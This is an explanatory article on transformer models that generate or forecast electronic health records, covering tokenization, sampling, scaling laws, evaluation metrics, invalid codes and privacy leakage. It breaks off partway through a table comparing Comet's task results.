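# Transformer models that generate electronic health records, and how they fail

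## What these models are and what they are used for

A generative model of electronic health records is a program that writes a patient's medical history one event at a time. Researchers train it on the records of real patients, often hundreds of thousands, and it then produces diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and gaps between visits that follow the patterns in those records. Most recent models use the transformer, the neural network design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their two main uses are forecasting what may happen to a real patient and producing artificial records that researchers can share where privacy rules prevent sharing real ones.

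### What a health record contains

An electronic health record (EHR) is a health service's dated record of a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests, procedures and visits. *A review on generative AI models for synthetic medical text, time series* (Loni, Poursalim and colleagues, 2025) also includes images, physiological signals and free-text notes, but transformers that generate EHRs work mostly on coded entries.

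Diagnoses carry codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), now usually in its tenth revision. The first three characters identify the disease, and further characters add detail. For example, E11 is type 2 diabetes, and E11.2 is type 2 diabetes with kidney complications. Drugs have a separate system, the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, whose codes also run from general to specific. In A10BA02, A stands for the digestive tract and metabolism, A10 for diabetes drugs, and the full code for metformin. Hospitals do not always use ATC. In *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer*, Renc, Jia and colleagues (2024) had to convert their hospital's drug codes to ATC before they could train their model, ETHOS.

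An invented patient with five events might look like this:

| Date | Event | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2019 | Diagnosis of type 2 diabetes | ICD-10 E11 |
| 4 March 2019 | Prescription of metformin | ATC A10BA02 |
| 10 June 2019 | Blood test: HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar | Test name and value, 7.4% |
| 22 November 2021 | Hospital diagnosis of a heart attack | ICD-10 I21 |
| 27 November 2021 | Prescription of atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol | ATC C10AA05 |

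A trajectory is one patient's events in time order, whether real or generated. Before training, developers turn each trajectory into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token can represent a diagnosis code, a range of values for a test result or a time gap.

The codes are by-products of care and billing. At the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV, a dataset that many of these models use, trained staff assign diagnosis codes for billing after reading the signed notes. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, add that a stay can have at most 39 billed diagnoses, and that the billing department has little reason to rank them perfectly by importance. A model trained on such data learns when diseases are recorded, which is only loosely tied to when people fall ill. The invented patient, for example, may well have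 had diabetes for years before March 2019.

### Predicting the next event

The models rest on a simple piece of probability. If x₁ to xₙ are the events in a record, the probability of the whole record is

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". This holds for any sequence whatever; the model's job is to estimate the factors. Suppose that it gives the diabetes diagnosis a probability of 0.02 as the opening event, metformin 0.4 after that, the blood test result 0.1, the heart attack 0.005 and atorvastatin 0.3. The product is about one in a million. Any one detailed history is improbable, so the useful comparison is between histories, or between two models' probabilities for the same history.

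Training adjusts the model at each position in real records so that it gives a higher probability to the event that came next. Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2024) write the objective in *Foresight* as the sum of the logarithm of that probability over all patients and positions. Nobody has to label the data, because the next event in the record is the right answer.

To generate a record, the computer draws one event at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. This is called autoregressive generation. Each drawn event becomes part of the history for the next draw, so an odd event early on can affect everything after it.

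Predicting one item at a time suits medical records less well than text, because several codes can belong to one visit with no true order among them, and the time between visits also carries information. In *Synthesize high-dimensional longitudinal electronic health records via hierarchical autoregressive language model*, Theodorou, Xiao and Sun (2023) split the probability by visit and then by code within the visit. They tried several orderings of the codes and saw no noticeable difference. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave their model, Delphi-2M, an additional output that predicts the waiting time to the next event, and they prevented it from using events with the same date to predict one another.

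Each factor in the formula depends on the whole earlier history, and a transformer uses that history through a calculation called attention. The model represents every event as a list of numbers. To predict what follows the heart attack in the example, it computes a weight for each event so far, based on how well that event's numbers match the numbers at the current position. It then combines information from the events in proportion to their weights. The heart attack might get a large weight and the blood test from two years before a small one. The model has a stack of layers, each of which runs this calculation several times in parallel and passes its output to the next. Delphi-2M, a small model, has 12 layers and 2.2 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A mask removes all later events from the calculation, so a prediction can use only the past.

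The models learn their attention weights during training. When Shmatko and colleagues examined the weights in Delphi-2M, they found that cancer diagnoses kept their influence for long periods, while septicaemia (blood poisoning) soon lost it. A conventional analysis of death rates in the same data showed a similar pattern, though Shmatko and colleagues caution against reading such dependencies as causes. Attention also has a limited reach. ETHOS can use only 2,048 tokens at a time, which may leave out relevant history for a patient with very dense records.

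### Forecasts and synthetic records

To forecast a real patient's risk of a stroke, for example, the user gives the model the patient's history and has it generate many continuations. The estimated risk is the share of continuations that contain a stroke. The US records company Epic has built such a model, Comet. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight* gives examples of decisions that Epic thinks Comet could inform, such as whether to admit a patient with abdominal pain or whether an early discharge is safe. A patient who needed a bed may go home if the forecast is too low, while a forecast that is too high may lead to unnecessary tests and treatment.

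A clinician may also have trouble spotting the error. *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage*, the protocol for a study in which participants see risk scores from a system built on ETHOS, states that the reasoning behind the scores "is not directly inspectable". Kraljevic and colleagues advise against using Foresight in its current form for clinical decision support because it models historical common practice, which may differ from current guidelines.

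Synthetic records are generated trajectories meant to stand in for those of real patients. The model starts with no patient information, or little more than a sex, and generates the whole history of a person who does not exist. Synthetic records are appealing because real ones are hard to share. Theodorou and colleagues point out that the risk of re-identification stays high even after names and other identifiers are thoroughly removed.

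No one's treatment depends directly on a synthetic patient, so a bad one does harm indirectly. A researcher who never sees the real data is unlikely to notice that a rare complication is missing from the synthetic version, and may build a faulty risk score from it. A synthetic trajectory can also harm a real person by reproducing their history, and nobody can recall the file once others have copied it.

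### From written rules to transformers

Synthetic health records existed before transformers. Synthea, an open-source simulator, generates them from rules. For each disease, its developers specify the states a patient can pass through and the probability of moving between them. A simulator like this isn't trained on patients' records, so it can't expose them, but it contains only the patterns its developers wrote down.

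In 2017, medGAN applied the generative adversarial network (GAN) to health records. A GAN pairs two neural networks: one generates records, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. medGAN covered 615 disease categories and had no time dimension. Later methods added time but still left out detail. SynTEG, for instance, merged codes into broader groups and dropped the rare ones, which left 1,276 variables. Even so, Loni and colleagues judged GANs superior for longitudinal records in the studies they reviewed.

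HALO (Theodorou and colleagues, 2023) generated visits in sequence, using 9,882 distinct ICD-10 codes without merging any. For Foresight (2024), a group at King's College London first converted clinicians' free-text notes into coded concepts. A later national version led to a dispute over the use of NHS data. ETHOS, also from 2024, focused on forecasting. Delphi-2M (2025) both generated records and forecast outcomes, and was trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research study of British volunteers.

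Waxler, Blazek and colleagues also introduced Comet in 2025, in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. They trained it on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients and found that it generally matched or beat models built for a single task. The simulator in *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) writes laboratory results as numbers with units and times events to the minute. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity* (2026) describes a new family of models that may eventually help with anything from chronic disease management to hospital operations.

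### The data behind them

MIMIC-IV, one of two datasets that are used often, contains records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers can obtain it if they complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. Version 3.1, released in October 2024 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*), covers 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458 stays in intensive care between 2008 and 2022. Because these are emergency and intensive care patients, the data include a lot about acute illness but little about ordinary life between hospital visits.

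To protect patients, the MIMIC team removed names and other identifiers and shifted each person's dates by a random offset. Intervals within one trajectory remain correct, but two patients with the same apparent year of admission may have been admitted years apart. The team also left out deaths more than a year after a patient's last discharge, so a model trained on MIMIC-IV cannot learn long-term survival from it. The team did not clean the data. Renc and colleagues found discharge dates that precede the admission date and deliberately left such errors in when they trained ETHOS. Absurd events in generated records may therefore reproduce errors in the real data.

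Cosmos pools de-identified records from health systems that use Epic's software and merges each patient's records from different systems. Epic's public *Cosmos* page lists 2,334 hospitals and 51,900 clinics. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, put the total at over 320 million patients and 23 billion encounters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. Cosmos is much broader than MIMIC-IV but much less open. Only health systems that contribute data can use it, so it is hard for outsiders to check results such as Comet's.

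### How researchers score the models

The most common score for a forecast is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a random patient who had the event than to a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Renc and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.921 for death in hospital, over 43,309 admissions of which 2.0% ended in death.

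That is a strong ranking, but AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If a model halved every predicted risk, its AUROC would not change. AUROC can also make forecasts of rare events look better than they are. Suppose an alarm on those admissions caught 80% of the deaths and wrongly flagged 10% of the survivors. It would flag about 690 patients who died and over 4,200 who lived, so roughly six out of seven alarms would be false.

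A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often events happen. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20 in 100 should have the event. Waxler and colleagues sorted patients into equal-sized groups by their predicted probability of an outcome, such as exactly one emergency visit in the next year. They then plotted each group's average prediction against the share of its patients who had that outcome. With perfect calibration, the points fall on the diagonal. The largest Comet model's predictions agreed well with the observed rates. Calibration alone does not make a model useful, however. A model that assigned every one of the 43,309 admissions a 2.0% risk of death would be perfectly calibrated overall but would not help a doctor decide which patients to watch.

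Both scores require held-out patients, real people whose records the developers kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorizing those records. Renc and colleagues held out 10% of patients, and Shmatko and colleagues held out 20%. Shmatko and colleagues also tested Delphi-2M, unchanged, on 1.93 million people in Danish registries. Its average AUROC there was 0.67, slightly below the 0.69 it reached on a later period of the British data.

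Held-out patients can also be used to judge synthetic records. If the synthetic records resemble the training patients more closely than they resemble comparable people outside the training data, copying is a likely explanation. Shmatko and colleagues found no such excess similarity in Delphi-2M's output. They also trained a second copy of the model on synthetic records alone. Its AUROC on real held-out patients was 0.74, which is 0.03 below the original's.

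### Implausible trajectories and leakage

Generated records fail in two broad ways. One is that the trajectory is implausible. The most basic kind of implausibility is a structural error, where the output is not a valid record entry, such as a diagnosis code that does not exist. Waxler and colleagues found that these errors were rare in Comet, and rarer in its larger versions. Sequences of valid codes that no real patient could have, such as a prescription after the patient's death, are harder to catch.

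Other distortions are hard to see in a single patient's record. UK Biobank gathers diagnoses from family doctors, hospitals, registries and questionnaires, but does not have every source for every participant. Delphi-2M predicted a septicaemia rate eight times as high in people who had any other hospital data as in those who had none. Some of that gap may arise because people with hospital records tend to be sicker, but some of it reflects which sources UK Biobank had for each person.

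The other failure is leakage, when a model or its output reveals something about a real patient in the training data. An outsider might work out that a person's record was in the training set (membership inference), or deduce an unknown fact about someone from facts already known (attribute inference). Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, attribute this risk to next-event training. A model given the start of a training patient's history may continue it with what really happened to that patient.

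Views differ on how far de-identifying the training data protects patients' privacy. Johnson and colleagues ask researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only under the same agreement as the data. Epic (2026) says that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information, but this is the company's own assurance. A model trained on records without names may still memorise them, and a long enough sequence of dated events can identify a person.

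Plausibility checks offer no protection here. A word-for-word copy of a real patient's record would pass every one of them.

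## Turning a patient's record into tokens

A transformer can read and write only the tokens in its vocabulary, a fixed list that developers choose before training. The model cannot recover any detail of a patient's record that these tokens do not capture. For example, if the vocabulary cannot distinguish an HbA1c of 7.4% from one of 7.6%, the model can neither learn from that difference nor generate it.

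ETHOS turns a patient's record into tokens using rules that people wrote for medical data, rather than the kind of algorithm that usually builds a chatbot's vocabulary by merging frequent strings of letters. Its developers published the whole procedure, and the team behind Comet borrowed from it.

### The ETHOS pipeline

The first step is to choose which parts of the database to use. Renc and colleagues took 12 tables from MIMIC-IV, including admissions, intensive care stays, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and test results. They left out clinicians' notes, which would need language processing first. They kept only the 200 most frequent laboratory tests, which make up 95% of all tests. Doctors may order a rare test because they suspect something unusual, so the missing 5% could matter more than its size suggests.

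MIMIC-IV spans the 2015 American switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, so the team converted the older diagnosis codes with a published table. They then sorted each patient's events by the patient's age at the time.

The third step splits long codes into parts. Diagnosis codes in ICD-10-CM, the American version of the ICD, have up to seven characters. ETHOS makes one token of the first three characters, a second of the next two and a third of whatever remains. E11.65, type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar, becomes E11 and 65. ETHOS splits drug codes after the third and fourth characters, so metformin (A10BA02) becomes A10, B and A02. Hospital procedures have their own seven-character system, ICD-10-PCS. ETHOS makes each character of these codes a token, so 34 tokens, one for each digit or letter the system uses, can represent any procedure.

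Splitting diagnosis codes into parts lets the model learn about E11 from every patient with type 2 diabetes, whatever their complications. But the meaning of the later parts depends on the category. The token 82 means altered mental status after R41 and something unrelated after another category, so the model has to infer its meaning from the preceding token.

ETHOS replaces each numerical test result with its decile. For each test, Renc and colleagues divided the results in the training data into ten groups of equal size, from Q1 for the lowest tenth to Q10 for the highest. Every test uses the same ten tokens. A sodium result therefore takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the decile, while a blood pressure reading takes three because it has two values. Renc and colleagues examined the lists of numbers that represent the ten tokens in the trained model and found them in the right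 order, although the model was never given that order. Q9 and Q10 were further apart than the middle deciles.

The fifth step inserts tokens for the time between events. The 13 tokens range from one for gaps of 5 to 15 minutes to one for six months. Gaps under five minutes get no token. ETHOS rounds gaps of more than a year to the nearest half-year and repeats the six-month token, so a gap of 1.4 years becomes three six-month tokens. It then deletes the original timestamps.

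Six further tokens at the start hold facts that the database treats as constant: sex, race, marital status, body mass index, age at the start of the record and the year in which the record starts. Age and year are in five-year bands. Renc and colleagues acknowledge that the year token is of little use in MIMIC-IV, because its dates are randomly shifted. *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of ETHOS that raises the number of gap tokens to 19 and records age to the year. To record age, it reuses the decile tokens as digits, so that Q5 and Q7 together mean 46.

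Some events have no reliable time, so the developers must decide where to put them. ETHOS places the SOFA score, which measures organ failure over the first day of intensive care, directly after the admission to intensive care, a day too early. To avoid using information from the future, ETHOS uses its own predicted score when it makes a forecast. In the example timelines that Renc and colleagues published, the diagnoses from a hospital stay also come right after the admission, although coders assign them after discharge. A diagram in Renc's doctoral thesis, *Foundation Model for Electronic Health Records* (2025), shows a leg injury recorded at the end of a stay moving to its beginning. This doesn't affect a forecast that starts at the admission token, but one that starts partway through the stay could draw on diagnoses that nobody had yet coded.

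### The example patient in tokens

Take the invented patient with diabetes and a heart attack, and suppose that she is 58 when her record begins in 2019 and that an HbA1c of 7.4% falls in the eighth decile. Under the original ETHOS rules, her record looks like this:

| Part of the record | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Constant facts | Female; race; marital status; body mass index; age 55–60; record starts 45–50 years after 1970 | 6 |
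| Type 2 diabetes (E11) | E11 | 1 |
| Metformin (A10BA02) | A10; B; A02 | 3 |
| Gap of 98 days | 3–6 months | 1 |
| HbA1c of 7.4% | HbA1c test; Q8 | 2 |
| Gap of 896 days | 6 months, five times | 5 |
| Heart attack (I21) | I21 | 1 |
| Gap of 5 days | 3 days–1 week | 1 |
| Atorvastatin (C10AA05) | C10; A; A05 | 3 |

The five events have become 17 tokens, plus the six constant facts. A real hospital stay would also add tokens for the admission, its type, the insurance, the discharge and the length of stay.

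Translating the tokens back gives a less precise record with no calendar dates. The five six-month tokens fit any gap from about two and a quarter to two and three-quarter years. Waxler and colleagues turn each gap token back into a time using the geometric midpoint of its range, which is the square root of the product of the shortest and longest gaps. For a gap of three to six months, that gives about 129 days, so the blood test would appear a month later than it really was.

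The blood test result has lost detail too, because a second result in the same decile would produce identical tokens. The top decile is especially crude because it covers everything from fairly high values to life-threatening ones. Waxler and colleagues, who use the same ten-part scheme in Comet, note that it can group together rare extreme values that matter clinically.

Their results suggest that the loss is considerable. They compared Comet's predictions of laboratory values about three months ahead with patients' actual values. For HbA1c, the largest Comet model was off by 1.21 percentage points on average, against 1.05 for the best model built for that one task. For total cholesterol, the errors were 43.0 and 31.4. The single-task models learned from the same coarse records but could output any number, whereas Comet had to choose a decile, and the researchers then drew a value at random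 from its range. Waxler and colleagues attribute the noise in the predictions to these coarse tokens.

Records also lose information when they are longer than the model's context window. The 2025 version of ETHOS can use only 2,048 tokens at once. Half the patients had records of 323 tokens or fewer, but the longest record had 221,122. ETHOS reserves the first six places for the constant facts, so a long record loses its oldest events but keeps the patient's age and sex. Comet has a window of 8,192 tokens but reserves no places, so a record that is too long loses its demographic tokens along with its oldest events.

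### Other ways to represent a record

HALO represents each visit as a list of zeros and ones, with one position for every code in its vocabulary. A one means that the code occurred during the visit. The list does not record the order of events within the visit, so a drug given before a test looks the same as one given after it. But a visit with 40 codes takes only one step in the sequence of visits, where ETHOS might need 100 tokens. Each position also stands for a complete code, so HALO cannot build a code from mismatched parts.

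HALO handles time more crudely. Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, point out that it sorts the gaps between visits into broad ranges, then picks a value uniformly at random from the range. This blurs the pattern in real outpatient visits, which cluster at intervals of 7 and 14 days. HALO also cannot represent the length of a hospital stay, which makes its records unsuitable for studying readmission within 30 days of discharge. Pang and colleagues were promoting a rival model, but a reader can check these objections against HALO's design without running anything.

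CEHR-XGPT is the successor to CEHR-GPT, which the same group at Columbia University introduced in 2024. CEHR-XGPT marks the start and end of each visit. A token for the type of visit follows the start marker, and for hospital stays, a token for the type of discharge comes before the end marker. Between visits, the model records the gap in whole days, with a separate token for each length up to 1,080 days. All longer gaps share one token, so gaps of three years and ten years get the same token.

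This would clearly improve the timing in the example patient's record, but it would leave out her blood test, because the data Pang and colleagues used contained only conditions, drugs and procedures. A single token would record the 994 days from her diabetes diagnosis to her heart attack.

Few patients have a gap of exactly 994 days, so the model has few examples of that token to learn from. Pang and colleagues therefore added a training task in which the model breaks each gap down into years, months and days. A gap of 396 days, for example, is one year, one month and one day. What the model learns about one gap of roughly two years can then help it with others of similar length. They also added a second task, in which the model estimates the length of the gap as a continuous quantity.

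Many earlier models had no gap tokens and instead added a time value to the numbers representing each event. Pang and colleagues show the problem with a toy example in which 1 means that an event happened, 0 means that it did not, and the model adds the day to each. If the first event is absent on day 0 and the second is present on day 6, the result is (0, 7). If both are absent, on days 0 and 7, the result is also (0, 7), so the model cannot distinguish the two patients. A separate token for the gap avoids this. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that exact collisions are rare in real models, which use hundreds of numbers per event, so the example does not show how much this weakness matters in practice.

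They also criticise the forecasting models. Foresight marks time only with a token for each new year of age, so two events a day apart look the same as two events 90 days apart, unless the patient has a birthday in between. They consider the ETHOS gap tokens acceptable for forecasts but too coarse for synthetic records, where researchers may want to study the timing itself. That seems right for outpatient care. In intensive care, ETHOS has the advantage because it can distinguish a gap of ten minutes from one of three hours, which a token for whole days cannot do.

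RawMed, which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2025, stays much closer to the hospital's own tables. It writes each row out as text, including the column names and values, and compresses that text before a transformer learns to generate it. A result of 7.4% can then remain 7.4%, and developers do not have to decide in advance which columns matter. The compression is needed because this approach uses far more text per event. Because numbers are written as strings of characters, the model can also get them wrong in ways that a decile token rules out.

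These representations are hard to rank overall because the models that use them also differ in data, size and purpose. Waxler and colleagues state that they did not test alternative vocabularies for Comet.

### Codes that do not exist

A model that writes a diagnosis code in parts can join parts that do not belong together. One of the real timelines that Renc and colleagues published contains R41.82, altered mental status, and M54.16, a problem with a nerve root in the lower back. ETHOS stores them as R41 and 82, and M54 and 16. Swapping the second parts gives R41.16 and M54.82, neither of which exists in ICD-10-CM. R41.1 is a form of amnesia with no subdivisions, and M54.8 has only M54.81 and M54.89.

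These are structural errors, and a computer can find them by looking up each code in the official list. This check misses wrong combinations that form valid codes. For example, if the model generates 65 after E10 instead of E11, the result is E10.65, the valid code for type 1 diabetes with high blood sugar.

Waxler and colleagues measured how often Comet makes structural errors, which are events whose tokens do not fit together. They had each of three models simulate a year for 20,000 patients, 25 times per patient, and counted the errors. A diagnosis or drug was an error if its code does not exist, a laboratory result if the test had no decile after it, and the start of a visit if the token for the hospital department was missing.

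| Type of event | Comet-S (62 million parameters) | Comet-M (119 million) | Comet-L (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.057% | 0.029% | 0.011% |
| Drugs | 0.037% | 0.023% | 0.0087% |
| Laboratory results | 0.0016% | 0.0009% | 0.0002% |
| Visit starts | 0.012% | 0.011% | 0.006% |

About one in 9,000 diagnoses generated by the largest model was invalid. Patients in the Comet dataset have 144 diagnoses on average. If errors fell at random, about 1.6% of synthetic histories with that many diagnoses would include at least one nonexistent code, and about 8% would at the smallest model's error rate. The true figures could be somewhat different, because Waxler and colleagues discarded simulations that ran out of tokens before the year ended, and those probably belonged to the patients with the most events.

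The larger models also trained on more data, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement comes from size. Laboratory results have by far the lowest rate, probably because any of the ten deciles can follow any test, whereas the second part of a diagnosis has to suit the first.

Giving each code a single token would eliminate the invalid diagnoses and drugs, since there would be no parts to mismatch, but it would require a larger vocabulary. Comet spells its diagnoses with 2,429 of its 7,105 tokens, while ICD-10-CM has roughly 70,000 codes. Comet-L represents each token with 2,048 numbers, so a token for every code would add more than 140 million parameters to a model of 1 billion. Comet-S uses 768 numbers per token, so it would gain about 54 million parameters and nearly double in size. Most of the new tokens would also be rare, and the model would have to learn each of them from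 a handful of patients without drawing on related codes.

Developers can keep the vocabulary small by leaving out rare codes. Comet gives one token each to the 1,500 most common procedures, which cover 97.3% of procedures in the data, and it can never generate the remaining 2.7%. ETHOS builds procedure codes from 34 characters, so it can generate any code, including invalid ones. For synthetic records, occasional invalid codes seem a smaller problem than missing procedures, because a user can find and delete an invalid code but cannot restore a missing procedure.

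### How much data the models need

The models differ greatly in scale. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) used the ETHOS tokens to train a model with 49.5 million parameters on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, whose records contain 290 million tokens. Comet-L has 1 billion parameters. Its dataset covers 118 million patients, 106 million for training and the rest for testing. The training records contain 136 billion tokens, about 470 times as many as the MIMIC-IV records.

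Before training the three Comet models, Waxler and colleagues wanted to know how large a model to build with a given compute budget. The compute used in training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The best size is large enough to capture the patterns in the data but small enough for the model to get sufficient training.

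To find it, they chose four budgets and trained models of various sizes at each, from a range of 2 million to 1 billion parameters. For each budget they plotted the model's prediction error against its size, fitted a curve and took the lowest point. They then looked at how the best size N and the best number of training tokens D grew with the computing budget C, and found

N = A × C^0.520 and D = B × C^0.512

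where A and B are constants. Because the exponents are almost equal, model size and training data should grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computing, the best model is about 3.3 times as large and trains on about 3.3 times as many tokens. Comet-L used around 209 times as much computing as Comet-S. The formulas imply 16 times the parameters and 15 times the tokens, and the actual increases were 16 and 19.

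The exponents are close to those for language models, but the best ratio of training data to model size is much higher. Waxler and colleagues put it at about 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual figure of about 20 for language models. Their own models used even more, from roughly 1,350 for Comet-M to 1,700 for Comet-L. An earlier and much smaller study on MIMIC-IV also found a high ratio, so it is probably not specific to Epic's data. It is unclear why medical events need so many tokens per parameter.

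These ratios count a token again each time the model trains on it. Comet-L processed 1.7 trillion tokens, or more than 12 passes through its 136 billion tokens of data. Even with 106 million patients, Waxler and colleagues had to reuse their data to train a model of 1 billion parameters, which is small by chatbot standards.

Hospital datasets fall much further short. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, a single pass through the 290 million tokens that Stibbe and colleagues had would suit a model with 290,000 parameters, and theirs was about 170 times as large. A larger model can still work well, because the ratio describes the most efficient use of computing, not a limit on size. But it has to train on the same patients many times. If every training batch was full, their model processed about 190 billion tokens, or about 660 passes through the data. Each pass is another chance to memorise individual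 patients, and Stibbe and colleagues trained the model to investigate this memorisation.

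## Simulating a patient's future and reading forecasts from it

On 27 November 2021, doctors have just prescribed atorvastatin to the invented patient with diabetes after her heart attack. To forecast her risk of a stroke within a year, the user gives the model her history so far (the prompt) and has it generate, say, 80 separate one-year futures. If four of them contain a stroke, the forecast is 4/80, or 5%.

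This is Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by repeated random draws. The same 80 futures also give her risk of kidney disease and her likely number of hospital visits, with no further training. A supervised model, which learns from examples labelled with the outcome, usually predicts one outcome over one period, so each new question needs a new model. The user can also read the futures that contain a stroke to see what came before it.

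The user has to define the event in codes. To find strokes, Waxler and colleagues searched the futures Comet simulated for the ICD-10 categories I60, I61 and I63. The definition should be the same for simulated and real patients. In their tests of new chronic disease, however, one matching diagnosis was enough in a simulated future, while a real patient needed two outpatient diagnoses or one from a hospital admission, emergency department or urgent care visit. A looser rule for the simulations raises the predicted risks, though it may hardly change how the model ranks patients.

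The event types listed for Comet do not include death, so it cannot forecast death directly. ETHOS and Delphi-2M can.

### Drawing the next event

At each step the model gives every token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score sᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, the computer draws from the probabilities that the model learned. A lower temperature favours the likely tokens, and a higher one gives the unlikely tokens more of a chance.

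Suppose the next token can only be a stroke, with a probability of 2%, or a routine visit, with a probability of 98%. At a temperature of 0.8, the stroke's probability falls to 0.8%. At 1.2, it rises to 3.8%, although the model is the same. Waxler and colleagues therefore generated all of Comet's futures at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Nucleus sampling, a common setting in chatbots, is even riskier for forecasts because it can exclude rare events, which are often the ones the doctor is asking about. The computer ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 95%, and draws only from that group. If the four likeliest tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 2%, the first three already reach 97%, so the fourth is dropped. If that token represents a stroke, no simulation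 will produce a stroke at that step. Dropping unlikely tokens suits a chatbot, because a single odd word can spoil a paragraph. It could also make synthetic records look tidier, but remove their rare diseases.

### Ending a simulation

Each simulation needs a stopping rule. To predict the length of a hospital stay, Comet generates events until it produces the token that ends the visit. To predict whether a patient will have a stroke within a year, it has to simulate the whole year, and an eventful year takes many more tokens than a quiet one. Waxler and colleagues capped each simulated future at 2,000 tokens, which is about 113 visits of average length. A patient who has dialysis three times a week could reach the cap before the year ends.

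How unfinished futures are counted can change the forecast considerably. Suppose that 20 of 80 futures hit the cap, five of them after a stroke, and that six of the 60 finished futures contain a stroke. Waxler and colleagues give a general formula that keeps an unfinished future only if the event has already happened, which yields 11 out of 65, or 17%. For their tests on diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, they discarded every unfinished future, which in this example would yield 6 out of 60, or 10%. That is too low, because if all 80 had run to the end, the answer would have been between 14% and 33%, depending on how many of the 15 futures that stopped without a stroke went on to include one.

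Allowing more tokens helps simulated futures finish. When forecasting new diseases, Waxler and colleagues retried unfinished futures up to twice. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, from the University of Tokyo, allowed 7,000 steps, and only two of its 26.5 million futures failed to finish, though they covered just seven days.

### How many futures are enough

A forecast from a limited number of futures is partly luck. If the model's true probability of an event is p, the chance that none of n futures contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error in the forecast, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a risk of 2%:

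| Futures | Smallest possible step in the forecast | Chance that no future contains the event | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 67% | 3.1 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 27% | 1.8 |
| 80 | 1.25% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 256 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9 |
| 4,900 | 0.02% | Practically zero | 0.2 |

With 20 futures, the forecast for this patient cannot be 2%. It will be 0% about two-thirds of the time, 5% about a quarter of the time, and 10% or more in the remaining 6% of cases.

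Simulating too few futures also makes it harder to rank patients by risk. If one patient has a 1% risk and another has a 2% risk, then with 20 futures each there is a 55% chance that both get a forecast of zero and can't be ranked. With 64 futures each, the chance is 14%.

The same noise can make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated. If 10,000 patients each have a 2% risk and the model simulates 20 futures for each, about 600 of them will get a forecast of 10% or more by chance, but only about 12 of those 600 will have the event. The model would look badly overconfident on a calibration plot, even though its underlying probabilities were correct.

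Waxler and colleagues varied the number of futures simulated per patient for three groups of tasks. Performance rose steadily, then flattened to differing degrees from about 64 futures. Forecasts of new diseases depended most on the number, which makes sense because each of those diseases affected fewer than 1.5% of patients. These curves are averages over thousands of people, so the flattening means that simulating more than 64 futures would do little for the overall score. But with 64 futures, a doctor whose patient has a 2% risk would still see a forecast of zero more than a quarter of the time.

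Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that risk takes about 4,900 futures. This is slow but feasible for short forecasts. The Tokyo simulator took about eight seconds on average to generate 256 week-long futures, so 4,900 would take around two and a half minutes. Year-long futures would take longer.

A model can also compute the risk without random draws. Waxler and colleagues suggest training Comet further on a specific task, so that it gives a probability in one step. *A Health Trajectory Model with Language-Informed Data Assimilation* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthArc, which predicts a single course for the patient and adds up the risk of death along it. Its concordance, a measure like AUROC that takes the time of death into account, was 0.814 on MIMIC-IV and 0.747 on eICU, an American intensive care database. The best conventional survival models reached 0.808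 and 0.657 with the same inputs. HealthArc is less flexible, however, because it forecasts only death and the physiological measurements it was trained to predict.

### How good the forecasts are

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks. In 12 of these, Comet had to fill in the events of a single visit, and they compared it with copying events from the patient's past. In the other 66, they compared it with the best of several supervised models trained for that task. A count from their published scores gives a mixed picture for Comet-L, the largest version:

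| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Comet-L better | Tied | Comet-L worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in type 2 diabetes | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Outcomes in high blood pressure | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
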